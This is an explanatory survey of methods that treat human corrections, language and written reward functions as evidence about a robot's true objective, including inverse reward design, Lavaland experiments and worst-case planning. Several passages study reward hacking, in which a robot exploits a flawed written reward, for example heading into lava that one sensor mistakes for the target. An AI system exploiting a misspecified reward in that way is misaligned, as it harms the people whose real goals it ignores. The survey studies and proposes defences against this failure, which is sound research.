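Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine words with pushes on a robot arm or a car's steering wheel. A driver who steers away from traffic cones may also steer away from a puddle, so the push alone doesn't reveal which she minds. If she speaks as well, one language model decides which features the words concern, and a second proposes a change to each weight and states its confidence. The program treats the proposed change as a noisy observation of the change she really wants. In this model, the most probable change to a single weight is

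(Δ + μ/v) / (1/p + 1/v)

where Δ is how much the push changed the feature and μ is the language model's proposal. The variance v is small when the language model is confident. The variance p says how freely the weight may move, and the program makes it large only for features that the words concern.

Suppose the push increased the distance to the cones and to the puddle by 1 each, and p is 1 for a relevant feature and 0.01 for an irrelevant one. The driver says "Stay away from the cones", and the language model proposes a change of 2 with v = 1/9. The weight for the cones rises by 1.9. The puddle is irrelevant and has no proposal, so its weight rises by 0.01. If she says only "Stay away!", the language model might mark both features as relevant and propose a change of 1 for each with v = 1. Both weights then rise by 1, as they would have after the push alone.

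Abi Nader and colleagues report that their method cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70 per cent compared with learning from pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining the two signals. But the method represents only part of the uncertainty about what "Stay away!" means. The driver probably means either the cones or the puddle, but the method treats each weight separately, so it can't represent that choice and instead estimates that she minds both moderately. Like Bajcsy and colleagues' method for pushes, it also keeps only its best estimate after each correction, so it loses the information that the first correction was ambiguous. And v depends on the language model's stated confidence, which helps only if the model tends to be right when that confidence is high.

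To clarify an ambiguous instruction such as "Stay away", Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, show a language model the person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, then ask what clearer instruction would explain the difference. If the demonstration swings out around a laptop, the answer should be "Stay away from the laptop". The language model then lists which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. During training, the program penalises the reward network if its output changes when any of the other numbers change. This is safer than deleting the other numbers, because the network can still use one that the language model wrongly left out. They report results up to 15 per cent better than those of earlier methods, with up to 4.7 times less data.

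When several clarifications are plausible, their program keeps them all and uses each as another training example, as though the person had said every one. If she swung around both a laptop and a table, the network learns that "Stay away from the laptop" and "Stay away from the table" both describe her route. That may be a good way to teach the network what the two phrases mean, but it doesn't estimate how likely she was to have meant each one.

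### Words for the features, demonstrations for the weights

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses language to choose the features and demonstrations to set their weights. Demonstrations show how a person wants a task done but not which features she cares about, and people can easily name those features in words.

When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX asks a language model whether the robot's current features can account for the remark. If not, the model adds one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it. The model then looks for a broader intention behind the remark and may widen the feature to cover all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot learns weights for the remaining features from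 demonstrations, using the choice formula.

In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

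Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant, but not for ease of use. The researchers had assigned them preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. According to the paper, FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or unusual, because it relies on the language model's common sense.

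Of these systems, FLEX commits most firmly to one interpretation. The paper starts with a Bayesian posterior over the sets of features the person might have in mind, but replaces it with the language model's single answer. If the model adds a feature the person doesn't care about, it does little harm, because the demonstrations can give that feature a weight near zero. But if the model widens "laptop" to "electronics" when she only cares about the laptop, no weight can fix the mistake, because the new feature doesn't distinguish her laptop from her phone. She has to notice the mistake and correct it in words.

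FLEX also loses part of what people say, because it uses language only to identify features and learns their weights from demonstrations. A user who tells the robot to stay "even further" from the laptop is asking for a larger weight on a feature the robot already has, but FLEX still sets that weight from the demonstrations alone.

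## Inferring the true objective from a written reward function

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward function needs interpreting as much as a push or a sentence does, even though it puts what the designer wants into numbers that a robot could optimise directly. The designer usually writes it with a few situations in mind, and she may write it badly. To use it as evidence, the robot needs a model of how designers choose what to write.

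A designer typically tries some reward weights, watches what the robot does, and adjusts them until the behaviour looks right. This process checks the robot's behaviour only in the environments she tried, not the weights themselves or situations that never occurred to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues capture this by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a reward function the better the behaviour it truly produces in the training environment, the setting she had in mind or tested in.

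### The definition and the formula

The paper starts from the reward design problem, introduced in earlier work by Satinder Singh and colleagues. A designer who knows the true reward, at least implicitly, has to choose a reward for a robot that will work in a known environment. Singh's group studied agents of limited ability, which can sometimes do better with a reward that differs from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead study a limited designer, whose written reward differs from the true one because she makes mistakes.

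Inverse reward design turns the problem around. The robot has a set of rewards that might be the true one, the training environment, a set of rewards that the designer might have written, a model of how a robot behaves when it optimises any of them, and the reward that she did write. From these it has to infer the true reward. The probability that she writes the reward r̃ when the true reward is r follows the usual choice formula:

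P(r̃ | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(r̃))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(r̃′)))

Here ψ(r̃) is the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it optimises the written reward r̃, and r(ψ(r̃)) is the reward that behaviour earns under r, a candidate for the true reward. If the behaviour is partly random, r(ψ(r̃)) is an average. The sum runs over every reward r̃′ that she might have written. Bayes' rule then turns the formula into a posterior over true rewards, as it did for walks and pushes.

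Suppose the garden is the training environment and its owner now designs the reward function. She gives a dirt step a weight of −1 and is choosing between −3 and −1 for a grass step. A robot with a grass weight of −3 takes route A along the path, and a robot with a grass weight of −1 takes route B across the lawn. She writes −3. Choosing between the two rewards amounts to choosing between the two routes, so at β = 1 the probability that her true grass weight is −3 rises from 0.50 to 0.88, the same increase as when she walked route A herself.

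This assumes the robot plans perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume the designer expects the robot to choose better trajectories only more often, with probabilities that again follow an exponential rule. The posterior is then 0.82, because a robot with either reward would sometimes take the other route, so her choice of reward affects the route less.

The formula never compares the number she wrote with the true weight. If she had written −10 instead of −3, a perfect planner would still have taken route A, and the evidence would have been the same. The evidence does depend on the list of other rewards she might have written. If the list contains three rewards that lead to route A and one that leads to route B, the posterior probability of −3 is only 0.77. With nine that lead to A and one that leads to B, it is 0.64. This is sensible, because if almost any reward she could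 have written would have kept the robot on the path, its staying there is weak evidence about what she wants. But it also makes the conclusion depend on the choices of whoever draws up the list, as it did for spoken commands.

### Lava

The robot will eventually encounter something that was not in its training environment. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' running example, an engineer writes a reward function with grass lawns and dirt paths in mind, and her robot then encounters lava.

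Suppose the garden robot has a third feature, the number of lava steps, and considers three possible true weights for it: −10, 0 and +10. It has no idea whether lava is terrible, harmless or wonderful, so each gets a probability of one third. Together with the two grass weights this makes six candidates, which start at 0.17 each. After the robot reads the written reward, with a grass weight of −3 and no mention of lava, their probabilities are as follows:

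| True grass weight | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The rows now differ, but each column still adds up to one third. The training garden has no lava, so every reward the designer might have written produces a route with zero lava steps. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in every term of the formula, and each possible lava weight keeps its prior probability.

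The literal reading gives lava a weight of 0, because omitting a feature from a weighted sum is the same as giving it zero weight. A dirt step has a reward of −1, so the literal robot prefers lava to dirt. If a new garden has a two-step lava route to the gate, the robot values that route at 0, against −4 for the path, and drives into the lava. Under the evidence reading, the robot learns only that the written reward is no guide to the value of lava, not that lava is dangerous. Its planner has to determine how to act on that.

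### Where the written reward can be trusted

Lava is the extreme case because the training environment provides no evidence about it. For other features, the environment usually provides enough evidence to answer one question but not another.

For example, suppose the designer wrote a reward of 100 for reaching the gate, when she could have written 0 and the robot would have stayed in the shed. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the gate's true worth being 2, 10 or 100 points. The trip along the path deducts 4 points, so writing 100 was a mistake if the gate is worth only 2. The probability of 2 therefore falls from 0.33 to 0.06, and the other two rise to 0.47 each. The robot has learned that the trip is worth making, but almost nothing about whether the gate is worth 10 or 100, even though the designer wrote 100. That difference would matter in a garden where the only route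 to the gate deducts 50 points.

The robot also can't tell which of two features the designer cares about if they always occur together in training. Suppose it recognises grass by its colour and its softness under the wheels, and in the training garden the green areas are exactly the soft ones. The designer puts a weight of −3 on green and 0 on soft. The robot would have behaved the same way there with the weights swapped, or with −1.5 on each, so it can infer only their sum. If it later comes to a strip of green concrete, it should be unsure whether she minds it driving across.

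| What the designer wrote | What the training garden supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Grass: −3 | The true weight is probably below −2 | How far below |
| Gate: 100 | The gate is probably worth more than 4 | Whether it is worth 10 or 100 |
| Green: −3, soft: 0 | The two weights probably add up to less than −2 | How the total divides between them |
| Lava: left out | Nothing | Everything |

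Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as the main benefit. Uncertainty about the reward is of little use by itself, since a robot that doubted everything equally could not act. The training environment determines which parts of the reward the robot is uncertain about.

They make the strong claim that if two rewards would produce similar behaviour in the training environment, the robot should consider them equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. The formula gives this result exactly for lava weights but only roughly for grass weights. True grass weights of −3 and −10 both make route A the best behaviour, but if they start out equally likely, the robot ends up assigning probability 0.47 to −3 and 0.53 to −10. The −10 weight is more likely because a designer who minded grass that much would have been less likely to make a mistake. The difference is small with β = 1 and shrinks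 further as β grows.

### What an omission means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their method as a pragmatic interpretation of rewards, by analogy with language. In terms of the rational speech acts model, the literal listener is a robot that optimises whatever reward it receives, the speaker is the designer who picks a reward with that robot in mind, and the pragmatic listener is the robot that works out why she picked it. As in Jeon and colleagues' treatment of commands, the speaker cares about what the literal robot will do and has no separate goal of being informative.

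The analogy could lead a robot to reason that a designer who minded lava would have said so, because people in conversation often mean something by what they leave out. The formula supports that reasoning if she watched the robot cross lava in training and didn't object. Suppose the training garden contained lava as a one-step shortcut to the gate, and she could have written rewards leading to the shortcut, the path or the lawn. She leaves lava out, and the robot takes the shortcut. If the true weights are −10 for lava and −3 for grass, the probability that she would write such a reward is about 0.002. It is 0.98 if lava is harmless and nearly 1 if lava is wonderful. The probability that the lava weight is −10 therefore falls from 0.33 to 0.001.

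So the same written reward, with the same omission, is strong evidence about lava in one training garden and no evidence in the other. A robot that has the reward function but no record of where its designer tested it cannot tell the two cases apart. Inverse reward design can infer the true reward only because the written reward depends on the training environment. Some recent theory, such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), instead models the written reward as independent of the environment given the true reward.

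### Why the sum is expensive

In the garden example, only the formula's denominator differs between true grass weights of −3 and −1. Route A contains no grass, so it is worth −4 under either weight, and the numerator is e⁻⁴ in both cases. The denominator is e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶ = 0.021 for a true weight of −3 and e⁻⁴ + e⁻² = 0.154 for −1. It is larger for −1 because, under that weight, the designer could have obtained a much better route by writing a different reward function, and the fact that she didn't is evidence against −1.

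Without the denominator, the robot would also favour any candidate objective that gives every behaviour a high score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with the denominator, adding the same constant to a feature on every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. Such a change shifts the score of every behaviour equally, so it shouldn't count as evidence about the true objective.

Each term in the sum is the value of the behaviour that some written reward would have produced, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find that behaviour. The garden has only two rewards and two routes. If the designer could have given each of six features any of ten weights, there are a million possible written rewards, each with its own planning problem. If the weights can be any real numbers, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many written rewards, and no computer can solve a planning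 problem for every one.

Statisticians call this kind of formula doubly intractable. Bayesian methods routinely ignore the constant that makes a posterior add up to one because it is the same for every candidate, but the sum inside the likelihood differs between candidates, so it can't be ignored. A robot's behavior under a written reward doesn't depend on the true reward, so the robot can plan once for each written reward, store the trajectories, and score them under every candidate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses this method. The amount of planning then depends on how many rewards the designer might have written, however many candidates there are for the true one.

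### Two approximations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to avoid computing the full sum. In the simpler one, the robot randomly samples a limited number of alternative rewards, plans for each, and adds up the results as though these were the only alternatives. They found that it helps to add a term for the behaviour that would be best under the candidate whose probability the robot is calculating.

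The garden example suggests why the extra term helps. If the robot samples only one alternative and it leads to route A, the sum is e⁻⁴ under both grass weights, and the robot learns nothing from the written reward. With the extra term, the calculation for a grass weight of −1 includes route B, the route a designer with that weight would have wanted. The posterior probability of −3 is then 0.81, fairly close to the exact 0.88. The best behaviour for a candidate contributes the largest term to the sum, but a random sample can easily miss it.

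The other approximation replaces the sum over written rewards with a sum over trajectories:

P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r) · [exp(r(ψ(r̃))) / Σ exp(r(ξ))]^β

where ξ runs over all trajectories in the training environment. The expression in the brackets is the probability that a person with a rationality of 1 would demonstrate the behaviour ψ(r̃). Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. The robot optimises the written reward in the training environment, notes what it did, and then pretends that the designer had demonstrated this behaviour β times. With β = 2 in the garden, the probability of −3 rises to 0.98, as it did after the robot had watched the owner take the path twice.

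This gives β a more concrete meaning than it has for most kinds of evidence. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it imagines. Imagining demonstrations also turns inverse reward design into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which has good algorithms. These still have to sum over trajectories for each candidate reward, but the robot no longer has to plan for every reward the designer might have written. This loses some accuracy, because the sum now includes behaviour that no reward on her list would produce. For example, with a dirt weight of −1, no grass weight makes a route with three dirt steps and one grass step the best of the three.

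Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't find it surprising that the written reward can be reduced to behaviour in this way, since they think information about behaviour is all it ever gave the robot. Their argument implies that a designer who thinks hard about a weight and gets it exactly right gives the robot no more information than one who stops at the first number that works.

### Asking the designer about rewards

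A single written reward function reveals which behaviour the designer considers best in the training environment, which often isn't enough to infer the true objective. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. In the training environment, the best choice is a nonstop flight for 7 dollars. She first gives price a weight of −1. When the program picks a worse flight for 6 dollars, she gives stopovers a weight of −5 and gets the flight she wants. She never notices that she forgot about overnight flights, because the program never chooses one by mistake. Inverse reward design correctly leaves the program uncertain about overnight flights, but it can't determine her preference.

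One remedy is to restrict which reward functions the designer can write. Suppose a flight-booking program offers her two that both ignore stopovers. One would buy an overnight flight for 6 dollars and the other a daytime flight for 8. She would choose neither flight freely, but picking the second reward function reveals that she minds flying overnight. If the designer never errs, a free choice from four reward functions shows only which is best, so it has four possible outcomes. Asking her to compare pairs can establish the whole ranking, which has 24 possible orders.

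Small questions also make the sum easier to compute, because it covers only the rewards the question offers. Most of the experiments considered a million candidates for the true reward, but the program built its questions from a pool of 100 written rewards and planned for those in advance. In a comparison with 10,000 candidates, as few as five answers to randomly chosen small questions led to better choices in new environments than full inverse reward design did. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further.

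The written rewards can be simpler than the true one, because the inference uses only the behaviour that a written reward produces. The program inferred a true reward with hundreds of terms for interactions between features from answers about rewards that were just weighted sums of features. A computer simulated all the answers with the same formula that the program used to interpret them. The experiments therefore show that the method learns more when that formula is correct, but they don't test whether it describes how people answer.

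### One reward for each environment

A designer usually has to consider several environments, and a reward weight that corrects the robot's behaviour in one can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, which has to work only there. The robot then combines these functions.

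Suppose the owner has a second garden, where the path to the gate takes ten steps and the lawn two, and she wants the robot to cross the lawn there. She writes a grass weight of −10 for the first garden to keep the robot on the path, and −1 for the second to send it across the lawn. Read literally, the two rewards contradict each other. Averaging them to −5.5 doesn't help, because two steps of grass would then total −11 points and ten steps of dirt −10, so the robot would stay on the path in both gardens.

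As evidence, the two rewards agree well. The first says that the true weight is probably below −2, and the second that it is probably above −5. The robot multiplies the likelihoods:

P(r | r̃₁, r̃₂) ∝ P(r) · P(r̃₁ | r, first garden) · P(r̃₂ | r, second garden)

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for true weights of −1, −3 and −10, and that in each garden she had one possible reward per route to choose from. At β = 1, the probability of −3 rises to 0.88, while that of −1 falls to 0.12 and that of −10 to almost zero. The robot settles on a weight that she never wrote for either garden, and it behaves correctly in both.

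Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who set the weights with sliders. In one study, 30 people wrote rewards for five grid worlds with different kinds of terrain. In the other, 60 people wrote rewards for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Four weights covered the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Everyone wrote both a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them. The researchers then measured regret, which here means the true reward lost in new environments compared with the best possible behaviour.

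Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret, and ratings for ease of use were 84.6 per cent higher. In the grid worlds, the average ease-of-use rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

Some of this advantage could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, since the usual approach gives the robot the single reward without any inference. Ratner and colleagues tested this by applying the same inference to the single reward. This improved its results in the grid worlds, but separate rewards still did significantly better. Separate rewards also did better than the single reward with inference in the study with the arm. In both cases the robot planned with the average of its posterior, so the results did not come from caution about uncertain weights.

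Three further experiments, with 80 people each, tested when the method helps. On average, designing separate rewards took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret. The method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With all five, the designer had to think about every weight each time, and with two there was little to get wrong, so the two approaches performed about equally. Designing separate rewards was significantly faster with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, though regret was lower in every case.

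One of these experiments also measured how many different rewards produce the desired behaviour in an environment. The fewer there are, the longer people take to find one, but the less regret the rewards they write lead to in new environments. This fits the theory well, because a reward that works where few others would is stronger evidence about the true one.

The participants saw the ideal trajectory and adjusted the sliders until the robot reproduced it, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. Without this setup, the researchers would have had no true reward to score them against. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. It is considerable because judging whether a trajectory is good enough is part of a designer's job, and the participants started with exactly the information that the inference is meant to extract from a written reward. The studies are good evidence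 that people can tune a reward for one environment at a time more easily than for five together, but weaker evidence about engineers who are still working out their own preferences.

### Choosing the next environment

If the training environment determines what a written reward can reveal, the robot could help choose that environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot propose environments for the designer to work on. It looks for environments where it expects her next reward to most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. The garden robot, for example, might ask what reward she would write for a garden with lava in it.

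One test used a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane, with a reward that weighs six features. The robot represents its posterior by a sample of candidate weights. When the designer writes a new reward, the robot scores each candidate with the choice formula and draws a new sample in which high-scoring candidates appear more often. With simulated designers, the proposed environments improved the inferred reward faster than randomly chosen ones or those with the most traffic and obstacles close to the car. Some of the proposed environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash.

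Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then wrote rewards over four rounds. The rewards they wrote for the proposed environments led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, in held-out test environments. The experts followed their own idea of good driving, unlike the participants who matched a given trajectory. But the list of violations covers only part of what makes driving good, and leaves out tailgating, for example.

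### What limits the method

Everything above assumes that the true reward is among the robot's candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of features as candidates throughout, and they warn that the inference can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the truth. If their robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture which terrain to avoid, and the robot would still compute a posterior over candidates that are all wrong.

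They also name as a limitation their simple model of the designer's errors, which treats each error as independent, while real designers may make systematic ones. Writing several rewards makes this more serious. If the owner forgets about noise in one garden, she will probably forget it in the next nine, and the robot will count ten written rewards as ten separate pieces of evidence that noise doesn't matter. Multiplying likelihoods is only safe when each is roughly right. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, look for a broader posterior to fall back on when two rewards conflict.

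The remaining limit is computation, because every version needs the robot to solve planning problems as part of the inference. In He and Dragan's method, the robot solves one for each candidate reward in each environment under consideration, at every round. This was practical because their simulator solves many simple driving problems at once. When the robot has to learn its behaviour by reinforcement learning, a single planning problem may take hours or days, and He and Dragan call the direct approach intractable.

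Few researchers seem to have worked on this problem, and there may be no paper from 2025 or 2026 that scales up inverse reward design. Recent work on flawed written rewards mostly uses other approaches. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites inverse reward design as earlier work, but trains the robot to do well under a set of plausible written rewards, those that correlate well enough with the true one, instead of inferring the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's reward and uses comparisons to correct it only where it gave high reward by mistake. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) aims to get the reward right from the start by helping the designer choose the features, then asking for her preferences to narrow down the weights.

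Progress may come from the approximation that treats a written reward as demonstrations, because Bayesian methods for demonstrations are improving. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents its method as a step towards inferring a posterior over rewards in higher-dimensional settings. *MAVRL* trains a neural network to approximate the posterior from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. It does not include written rewards, but in principle a robot could optimise the written reward once in the training environment and pass the resulting trajectories to such a method as if the designer had demonstrated them.

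## How a robot acts when the written reward is evidence and not ground truth

Inverse reward design gives the robot a probability for each possible true objective, but the robot still has to choose one route. Suppose the garden robot comes to a patch of lava. It can take a shortcut of two dirt steps and one lava step, or a detour of six dirt steps. A dirt step has a weight of −1. The designer left lava out of the written reward and the training garden had no lava, so the robot still considers its three starting weights for a lava step, −10, −1 and 0, equally likely.

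| How the robot plans | Lava weight it uses | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | 0 | −2 | −6 | Shortcut |
| Average over the objectives | −3.67 | −5.67 | −6 | Shortcut |
| Worst case | −10 | −12 | −6 | Detour |

The robot that averages over the objectives takes the shortcut even though it assigns a one-in-three probability to lava being terrible. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot that maximises expected reward plans as if the average reward were the true one. The lava weights from the earlier example, −10, 0 and +10, average to 0, so the robot treats lava as it would under the literal reading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided against this kind of planning because it ignores the uncertainty that their method is designed to infer.

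If the three weights and their probabilities are right, averaging correctly favours the shortcut, by a third of a point. But the robot has no evidence about lava, so it has little reason to trust these numbers. If its list had contained −12 instead of −10, the average would have favoured the detour. An average that is so sensitive to one weight is a poor basis for driving into lava, which would destroy the robot.

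### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning instead. Their robot draws a sample of possible weights w from its posterior and judges each trajectory by its lowest score under any of them. It chooses the trajectory ξ that maximises

min over w of r(ξ; w)

A second version takes the minimum separately at each step, so the robot maximises

Σ (min over w of r(sₜ; w))

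where sₜ is the state at step t.

The two versions give the same result for the shortcut because lava is the only uncertain surface on it. Suppose another route has one step of lava and one of ice, and the robot thinks either lava has a weight of −10 and ice 0, or the other way round. The route is worth −10 in both cases, so its whole-trajectory worst case is −10. Its per-step worst case is −20, because the robot assumes lava is bad at one step and ice is bad at the next, although neither possibility makes both bad. If a detour is worth −15, a robot using the whole-trajectory version crosses the lava and ice, while one using the per-step version takes the detour.

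The per-step version was substantially more robust when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods before their main experiment, even though it looks too pessimistic. They suspect that sampling explains the result. Suppose lava and ice each have a one in three chance of a weight of −10, independently of each other, and the robot samples five sets of weights. The per-step version accounts for both dangers if each gets −10 in at least one set, even if the sets are different, which happens with probability 0.75. The whole-trajectory version does so only if both get −10 in the same set, which happens with probability 0.45. The per-step version is also easier to plan with, because each state has one fixed score.

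### Worst compared with what?

Worst-case planning can also choose a different route depending on what counts as zero. Suppose the programmer scores each route by how much better it is than the detour, so the detour is worth 0 whatever the lava weight. The shortcut is then worth −6, +3 or +4. Its worst case is −6, so the robot takes the detour. If she scores each route against the shortcut instead, the shortcut is worth 0 and the detour is worth +6, −3 or −4. The detour's worst case is −4, so the robot takes the shortcut.

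The two versions differ only in where the zero point is. The robot's beliefs are the same in both, and each possible lava weight ranks the two routes in the same order. Under worst-case planning, the robot picks the option that counts as zero unless another option beats it under every weight in the sample. A robot that maximises the average picks the shortcut in both versions, because the shortcut averages a third of a point more than the other route wherever the zero is.

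The designer therefore has to choose a reference point deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The first is the initial state. If the robot is very unsure about everything it could do, it tends to stay where it is. Suppose reaching the gate is worth 6 points and the shortcut is the only route. The trip is worth 4 points on the literal reading and 0.33 on average, but −6 in the worst case, so the cautious robot stays in the shed.
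- The second is the average features of the robot's behaviour in the training environment. A robot with this reference point falls back on behaviour that resembles what the designer saw.
- The third is the range of trajectories available. The robot subtracts log Σ exp(r(ξ; w)) from each score, where the sum runs over all trajectories, and so looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every set of weights.

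The training features worked best in their comparison. They think this is because the test maps were similar to the training maps, so the robot could usually find a trajectory like those from training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

### Lavaland

The main experiment used Lavaland, a family of grid worlds with dirt, grass and a target. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava. In the test maps, 5 per cent of the cells were lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that optimised the written reward literally with robots that inferred a posterior, using either of their two approximations, and then planned for the worst case. They counted the runs in which the robot touched lava.

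In the simplest condition, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. As in the garden, the written reward provides no reliable evidence about the lava weight. The literal robot may drive through the lava, while the cautious one goes around it.

Another condition tests reward hacking, in which a robot scores well on the written reward but does badly on the true objective. The robot has two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. They always agree in training. In the test maps, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A literal robot whose written reward relies on the wrong sensor heads for the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design is uncertain which sensor the designer meant, just as it was uncertain between the grass's green colour and its softness. It plans for the worst case, so it goes to the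 real target, where both sensors agree.

Both conditions are artificial, because a designer who forgets about lava won't have built a lava detector. In the harder conditions, the robot sees no terrain labels, only 50 numbers at each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each type of terrain. The intended rewards are +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fits a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to 1,000 labelled examples of these three terrains. Many other weighted sums would have led to the same behaviour in training, but they give different rewards to cells that look like none of the three. The robot can therefore detect that the reward for lava is uncertain, even though it has no concept of lava.

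In the other version, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then assigns rewards to those labels. Every method did much worse here. The classifier has to give lava one of the three labels, and when a map has several lava cells, it has a fair chance of labelling at least one of them as target. The inference is also harder, because the robot has to match behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a weighted sum of the raw numbers, and work out its uncertainty about that sum.

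Inverse reward design with worst-case planning reduced contact with lava in the conditions with terrain features, and nearly as clearly in those with raw observations. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the inference from that of the caution, because no robot planned with the average of the posterior. The measure counts only runs that touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, and the count doesn't show how much reward the cautious robots lost by taking detours. The researchers generated the written rewards with their own procedures, so the experiment didn't test mistakes made by real designers.

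### The pot of gold

Everything new in Lavaland was bad, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from something good, such as a giant pot of gold. Suppose the unfamiliar surface on the shortcut has a weight of −10, −1 or +50, equally likely. The shortcut is now worth 11 points on average, against −6 for the detour. The cautious robot takes the detour anyway, because the shortcut's worst case is still −12.

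Strict worst-case planning also ignores how likely the worst case is. If the lava weight is −10 with 1 per cent probability and 0 otherwise, the shortcut is worth −2.1 on average, but a robot that considers the −10 still takes the detour. Whether it considers the −10 depends on which sets of weights it happens to sample. The chance of including the −10 is 63 per cent in a sample of 100 sets and about 10 per cent in a sample of 10. The robot's caution therefore depends on how much computing time it has for sampling, which a designer is unlikely to want.

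Economists and engineers have milder rules. One is to average only the worst outcomes, those that make up a tenth of the probability. In the original example, that tenth falls entirely within the one-third chance of −10, so the shortcut scores −12 and the robot takes the detour. If the chance of −10 is only 1 per cent, the shortcut scores −3 and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work on rules of this kind but leave the comparison for later. Even with a milder rule, the robot needs more evidence to distinguish lava from gold.

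### Asking before acting

Suppose the robot can ask the designer about lava before choosing a route. If the designer says the weight is −10, it takes the detour and gets −6. If the designer says −1 or 0, it takes the shortcut and gets −3 or −2. Asking raises its expected reward from −5.67 to −3.67. So uncertainty changes the behaviour of a robot that maximises expected reward, provided it can learn something before it acts, as in the off-switch game. The literal robot expects −2 with or without the answer, so it has no reason to ask.

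The strict worst-case planner doesn't ask either. Its worst case is −6 whether it takes the detour straight away or asks first, because the answer may be that lava is terrible. If there is any penalty for asking, this robot won't ask. A designer who wants a robot to be cautious when alone and to ask questions when she is available has to use expected value, or something like it, to decide when it asks.

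The robot also needs to ask questions that the designer can answer. In active inverse reward design, she can pick from a small set of written rewards. Mindermann and colleagues also let her tune one or a few weights, as if with sliders, while the program fixes the others at values that make her answer informative. She can then choose among many rewards while thinking about only a few features.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question on two problems. In one, the program picks one of 100 flights described by 20 features. In the other, an agent moves around a small grid with 20 objects, approaching the hot ones and avoiding the cold ones. After each of 20 questions, they measured how much true reward the program lost in unseen environments. Well-chosen questions increasingly outperformed random ones, since a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains.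 Even questions with a single adjustable weight worked well. The program learned faster when questions contained larger sets of rewards, but the simulated designer answered questions with large sets as accurately as those with small ones, which the researchers call unrealistic.

The program always planned with the average of its posterior, so these gains came from better information rather than caution. In one test, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the program assumed a weighted sum. It became confident and still chose badly. Risk-averse planning would probably not have helped much, because the program had few possibilities left to guard against.

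Active inverse reward design would not help with the lava, however. All its questions concern behaviour in one training environment, so the answers can't reveal the weight of anything missing from that environment. Mindermann and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that the program choose the environments as well.

### Asking about a new environment

He and Dragan's assisted reward design starts from the observation that designers revise a reward whenever they find a situation where it fails, sometimes after the robot is already in use. The robot expects these revisions and tries to bring them forward by proposing the environments where it would learn most from a revision. It looks only one revision ahead, and to save computation it assumes that the designer's next reward will equal the true one.

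The designer can respond by writing a reward for the new environment alone or one that works for every environment so far. In tests with simulated designers, the proposed environments did better than random and difficult ones in both cases. Planning with the average of the posterior, without any special caution, also beat optimising the latest written reward, which directly supports treating written rewards as evidence.

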